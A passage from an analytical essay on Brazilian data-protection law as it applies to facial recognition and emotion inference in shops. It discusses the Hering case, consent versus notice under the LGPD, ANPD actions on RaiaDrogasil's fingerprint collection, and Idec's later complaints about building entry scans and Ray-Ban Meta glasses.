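The review did find, however, that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. A shop comparing two window displays might therefore learn something from thousands of smiles, even if no single smile is reliable evidence of how someone feels. Access Now's claim that such inferences are "invalid" is fair for a single passenger but too strong for averages over a crowd.

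European Union lawmakers have since cited the same three scientific criticisms in the preamble to the AI Act. Since February 2025, the Act has banned emotion inference in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses. The ban does not cover shops.

An emotion reader can threaten a shopper's privacy even if it works badly. The camera captures her face whether or not the system labels her correctly, and a wrong label is still information about her, which the shop may use in deciding how to treat her. Access Now made a similar point about gender, because software that offers only "male" and "female" will misclassify some trans people and has no correct answer for non-binary people. A bad emotion reader may still be less of a threat than a good one, since it does not really discover what anyone feels. Access Now's complaints that the system intrudes on people's emotional lives and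 that it cannot read emotions are therefore in some tension.

Inaccurate readings weaken the company's position under the LGPD. The law requires personal data to be accurate and limits processing to what is necessary for its purpose, and it is hard to argue that a shop needs readings that are mostly wrong. More accurate software would remove that objection, but the shop would also learn more about what its customers had chosen to keep private.

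## What consent in a shop requires, and Idec's later cases

A shop that accepts that it is processing personal data still has to work out what it owes the people it films. Senacon did not need to settle this in detail to fine Hering. The three main proposals are that the shop must put up a notice, that it must get each shopper's agreement before filming her, or that it must not use the cameras.

### Notice, consent and prohibition

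A notice is the easiest standard for a shop to meet, because the shop could put up a sign and carry on as before. Bill 2537 of 2019 would require such signs.

Idec wants more than this. *Reconhecimento facial e o setor privado*, a 2020 good-practice guide by InternetLab and Idec, says that shoppers must consent through a positive act before any image is captured. They might, for example, agree on a device at the entrance or scan a QR code that activates the system. Shoppers who don't consent must still be able to use the shop. The guide also calls for signs, but as a precondition for consent rather than a substitute for it.

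The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, went further in its 2021 guidelines on facial recognition. It said that private companies should not use the technology in uncontrolled environments such as shopping centres, particularly for marketing or private security. It reasoned that companies need people's explicit consent, which they can realistically get only in a controlled setting. The guidelines are not binding, and Brazil is not a member of the Council.

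The strictest standard does not cover the widest range of cameras. InternetLab and Idec count any technology that can detect a face as facial recognition, which would include a camera that only logs smiles. The bill covers only identification. The Council of Europe defines facial recognition as identifying people or verifying who they are, but it also discusses categorisation and emotion inference, so it is debatable whether its ban would apply to a system like the one reported at Hering.

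InternetLab and Idec also propose a test that comes before consent. A company should ask whether face reading is the only way to achieve its goal, and choose a less invasive method if one exists. A clothing shop would struggle to pass this test, because it can learn which shirts people like by counting sales and returns. Shop assistants could also ask customers why they picked up a shirt and put it back, which sales figures do not show.

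### Is a sign at the door enough?

The retailers' case for notice is mostly practical. Shops already film customers for security and put up signs about it, so people know roughly what such a sign means. Asking every shopper for consent would slow them down, and they would soon learn to agree without reading. It would also make the data less useful. If three in a hundred shoppers agreed (an invented figure), a store with 1,000 visitors a day would record only 30 faces, many of them probably of people who already liked the brand.

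Some of these ideas appeared in the ANPD's 2025 consultation on biometric data. ANPD (2025) summarises the 88 submissions and reports that about 78% came from people representing organisations that process data. Contributors broadly supported visible notices that give the purpose, the legal ground, the storage period and any sharing with others. But most opposed a single fixed method and wanted companies to choose one that suited their size, the context and the risk. Many also denied that consent ranks above the other legal grounds.

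Idec replies that entering a shop is not agreement. The LGPD defines consent as a free, informed and unambiguous expression of a person's will, for a particular purpose. A woman who walks past a sign to buy socks may not have seen it, and if she did, the company cannot tell whether she agreed or just needed the socks. The contributors to the consultation agreed with Idec that consent requires an explicit act and that a company cannot presume it from silence. The complaint about spoiled data does not help the retailers either, because a company can hardly treat everyone as having agreed on the grounds that few people would.

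Idec is right about consent, but that does not rule out the argument for notice. A company can admit that its customers have not consented and argue that it does not need their consent because it relies on another legal ground. Whether that argument succeeds depends on the LGPD.

### A store like Hering's under the LGPD

Suppose a clothing shop installs cameras above its racks today. The software finds each face, estimates the person's age group, sex and expression, and discards the image within a second. The shop keeps only totals for each garment. If the argument about capture is correct, the shop is processing personal data while the image exists, and the LGPD applies.

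Almost everything then depends on whether the data are sensitive. InternetLab and Idec think they are, because the software analyses the reference points of a face and draws inferences about the person, which they say makes the data biometric. But the European definition they use to illustrate this covers only data that allow or confirm someone's unique identification, which the shop's software is not designed to do. Their argument is stronger when they point out that a face can reveal racial or ethnic origin, which the LGPD lists separately as sensitive. This would cover software that estimates race, but not obviously software that estimates only age, sex and mood.

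Most contributors to the consultation shared the industry groups' narrow definition of biometric data. Others would include data that companies use only for general classification, and some would ask whether identification was technically possible, whatever the company's stated purpose. The shop's camera images would probably count as biometric data under that last test, since the same images could be fed into a recognition program.

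If the data are not sensitive, the shop can try to rely on legitimate interest under article 7. It would need a specific and lawful purpose, and it would have to use only necessary data and respect shoppers' reasonable expectations. A clear sign would help with those expectations, so on this reading a notice might be enough. The shop would still have serious difficulty showing that the data are necessary, because facial expressions reveal feelings poorly.

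If the data are sensitive, article 11 applies and legitimate interest is no longer available. Besides consent, the article allows processing that is indispensable for one of a short list of purposes, and none of them fits the shop well:

- **Legal duties and public policy.** No law obliges a shop to read faces, and it is not a public body.
- **Research.** The LGPD reserves this ground for public or non-profit research bodies, which excludes a retailer's market research.
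- **Legal rights, including rights under a contract.** A shopper who looks at a rack has not yet agreed to buy anything.
- **Life and health.** Neither is at stake.
- **Fraud prevention and the person's own security.** This covers identification and authentication in electronic systems. A shop that insists it identifies nobody can hardly rely on it.

That leaves consent, which is difficult to get from shoppers before a camera over a rack films them. Stickers for shoppers who agree would not work, because the camera would have to film everybody to find the stickers. A screen at the entrance has a similar problem if those who agree and those who refuse then walk among the same racks. The shop could put its cameras in one marked area and display the same clothes elsewhere. A better solution would be a mirror with a camera that stays off until a shopper presses a button and is angled to avoid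 filming anyone behind them.

A shopper who refuses facial recognition must be able to buy the same clothes and move around the store easily. It is less clear whether the shop may offer a discount to those who agree, and contributors to the consultation disagreed about whether incentives undermine consent. A small discount, such as five per cent off a T-shirt, seems harmless, but a large enough one would in effect penalise shoppers who refuse and pay the ordinary price.

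Consent rules are hardest to apply to children. InternetLab and Idec would allow a shop to capture a minor's face only with a parent's or guardian's specific consent, and from the age of 16 the teenager would also have to agree. They would also forbid using minors' data for market research, which is the whole purpose of these cameras. The shop would therefore have no reason to record a child, yet its software has to examine a face to estimate whether it is a child's. Their guide proposes a sign barring unaccompanied minors from the shop. That is hard to reconcile with the guide's own rule that nobody should lose access for refusing, and a fifteen-year-old shopping alone could reasonably object.

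The ANPD has read the law on children more loosely. In 2023 it said that companies may process children's data on any of the ordinary legal grounds, as long as the child's best interests prevail. This probably makes no difference here, since it is hard to see how measuring a child's reaction to a shirt serves her interests. The mirror would avoid most of the problem, though a child could still press the button.

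Queiroz (2026), in *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar*, reported that the agency also found the legal basis for using facial recognition on pupils in Paraná's public schools inadequate, and that the state had not demonstrated any benefits. Children have less choice about attending school than about visiting a shop, but a retailer would probably find it harder than a school system to show that the technology benefits them.

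### RaiaDrogasil's fingerprints

The ANPD has applied some of these ideas to RaiaDrogasil, a pharmacy chain whose collection of biometric data Idec had challenged. The agency opened an investigation into pharmacies and loyalty schemes in May 2023. Idec asked to join as an interested third party, the role it had in the Hering case. The ANPD refused, but let Idec submit studies and opinions as a collaborator.

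According to a technical note by ANPD (2025), RaiaDrogasil collected fingerprints, not facial data, through Univers, a scheme in which employers and associations offer their members discounts. Customers gave a fingerprint if they wanted their purchases deducted from their wages. The company relied on the fraud-prevention ground, so it did not claim to need consent.

The agency's staff doubted that RaiaDrogasil needed the fingerprints. They wrote that card payments usually require only a PIN, and that the federal government's gov.br platform protects sensitive records with two-factor authentication. They added that collecting fingerprints to make customers safer creates a new risk, because criminals can use leaked biometric data for identity theft. They recommended ordering the company to offer another way of verifying identity, so that nobody would have to give a fingerprint to get the benefits.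 Under their recommendation, the company could continue to take fingerprints from customers who didn't choose the alternative, if it managed the risks.

This is close to the 2020 guide's position on refusal, but the staff reached it by asking whether the data were necessary, not whether customers had consented. By the same reasoning, a shop that reads faces would have a weaker case, because preventing somebody from charging medicine to another person's wages is a stronger reason to collect biometric data than finding out whether customers like a shirt.

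The note discusses consent separately, in relation to medicine discounts that customers receive in return for personal data. The staff thought these discounts were so large that hardly anyone would turn them down. They concluded that the consent was not free, and would not be even if customers had full information. They also suspected that some of the discounts were fictitious, because the official price ceilings for medicines are far above normal market prices. People need medicine more than new clothes, so this does not transfer directly to a clothing shop, but it shows why even a clear sign may not be enough when refusing is expensive.

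RaiaDrogasil also declined to tell the agency how long it stored different kinds of data, saying this could expose its security arrangements. The agency's staff saw no reason to treat storage periods as a trade secret and recommended ordering the company to hand over the documents. A similar order would have been a good way to check Hering's claim that it had kept its records only briefly.

The most serious suspicion, separate from the fingerprint issue, was that RaiaDrogasil had built behavioural profiles from sensitive data without a legal basis and used them to sell targeted advertising. The staff recommended a sanctioning proceeding over this. The status of that case is unclear. Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD*, reported that the agency had opened 36 sanctioning proceedings since November 2020 and finished only eight by October 2026.

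In a separate case, a court ordered the pharmacy chain Drogasil to pay R$10 million for requiring customers' taxpayer numbers in exchange for discounts, according to DOL's *Rede de farmácias é condenada a pagar R$ 10 mi* (2026). That is about 170 times what Senacon fined Hering over facial recognition.

### The rules that Brazil still lacks

The ANPD has been slow to write its rules on biometric data. *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* (Machado and Vieira, 2026) places biometric data in the first of four priority groups, which consists of projects carried over from the previous agenda. It leaves open whether the agency will issue a regulation or only guidance. Parameters for valid consent are in the last group.

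Queiroz reported that the biometric rules were still pending in October 2026, when ANPD had completed or closed only two of the 19 items on its agenda. A month earlier, the agency had proposed facial recognition as a topic for 2027–2028 and invited comments until 16 October (ANPD, 2026). The 2025 consultation has ended but has not yet produced a rule that a shop could follow.

The version of Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338 of 2023, that the Senate approved in December 2024 would class biometric systems for recognising emotions as high-risk, which would bring duties such as impact assessments, but it would not ban emotion inference in shops. The high-risk rule refers to systems for biometric identification and authentication, so a shop that only logs smiles might again argue that the rule did not apply to it. After the Senate vote, the bill went to the Chamber of Deputies. The ANPD did not mention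 an AI law when it described the laws it enforces in September 2026, which suggests that the bill had not passed by then.

Some contributors to the biometric consultation wanted to restrict or ban emotion inference. They were answering a question about behavioural biometrics, such as voice and typing patterns, so they may not have had shop cameras in mind. Other contributors saw legitimate uses for behavioural biometrics, including preventing banking fraud and monitoring patients.

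### From shops to front doors and glasses

Idec later supported members who faced compulsory face scans at the entrances to residential buildings, in an opinion written after a 2022 constitutional amendment made data protection a fundamental right. It also applied its argument to commercial premises. The systems in residential buildings identify people, which nobody has shown that Hering's did. Residents usually know about the camera but object that they cannot refuse the scan.

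Idec's demands changed accordingly. Its letter to Hering focused on information and consent, but the opinion says that compulsory face capture is an abusive practice even if the building provides all the relevant information. Idec wants every building that uses facial recognition to offer an alternative, such as a key or a code. Idec says at one point that this alternative should not use biometric data, including fingerprints, but later lists a fingerprint among the acceptable options.

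There is a strong case for offering residents an alternative to facial recognition, since keys have long worked and residents can hardly avoid their own front door. Idec's legal argument is weaker because it relies on the Consumer Code, which Brazil's Superior Court of Justice has generally held does not govern relations between a residential building's owners' association and the owners. The argument fits a shop or a commercial building better. Idec also goes too far in suggesting that facial recognition is too flawed for the fraud-prevention ground ever to apply in practice. Error rates vary between systems, and a building could in principle test its own.

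In August 2026 Idec and Coding Rights, a Brazilian digital rights organisation, filed a complaint with the ANPD, Senacon and federal prosecutors about cameras that customers wear, in this case Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses. The wearer can record video and sound by tapping the frame. Coding Rights (2026) explains that people can see when somebody raises a phone to film them, so they have a moment to turn away or object. The glasses signal that they are recording only with a small light, which the wearer may be able to block.

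The complaint shares the Hering letter's central concern that a camera may capture people who do not know about it and have not agreed. But Hering's shoppers were at least its customers, and the company could have put up a sign or a screen in the store. People filmed by a stranger on the street may never have dealt with Meta. Idec and Coding Rights argue that the Consumer Code still protects them, because it treats anyone affected by a dangerous product as a consumer.

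The LGPD does not apply to individuals who process data for purely private, non-commercial purposes, which would cover much ordinary filming with the glasses. The two organisations therefore have a better case against the companies than against wearers. They ask for investigations of Meta's Brazilian subsidiary and the company behind Ray-Ban's online shop, and stress that recordings go to Meta's servers, where contractors may review them to train AI models.

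The 2026 complaint asks the authorities to act, and some of its requests are much more specific than Idec's letter to Hering, which ended with questions. Coding Rights and Idec want the ANPD to demand an impact assessment with a separate section on risks to women and children, and to create a free channel through which people who do not own the glasses can exercise their data rights. They also want it to forbid Meta from activating any function in Brazil that recognises other people's faces without prior authorisation, with a daily fine if it disobeys.

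Meta had not switched on such a function. Press reports in February 2026 described internal plans for one called "Name Tag", and inactive code for it was in the companion app until June. Idec and Coding Rights argue that removing the code is no guarantee, because Meta could restore it with a software update. Their request is narrower than the Council of Europe's ban, since the ANPD could authorise the function later. But granting it would require Meta to justify face identification before using it, whereas Idec had to ask Hering about cameras that were reportedly already in the store.
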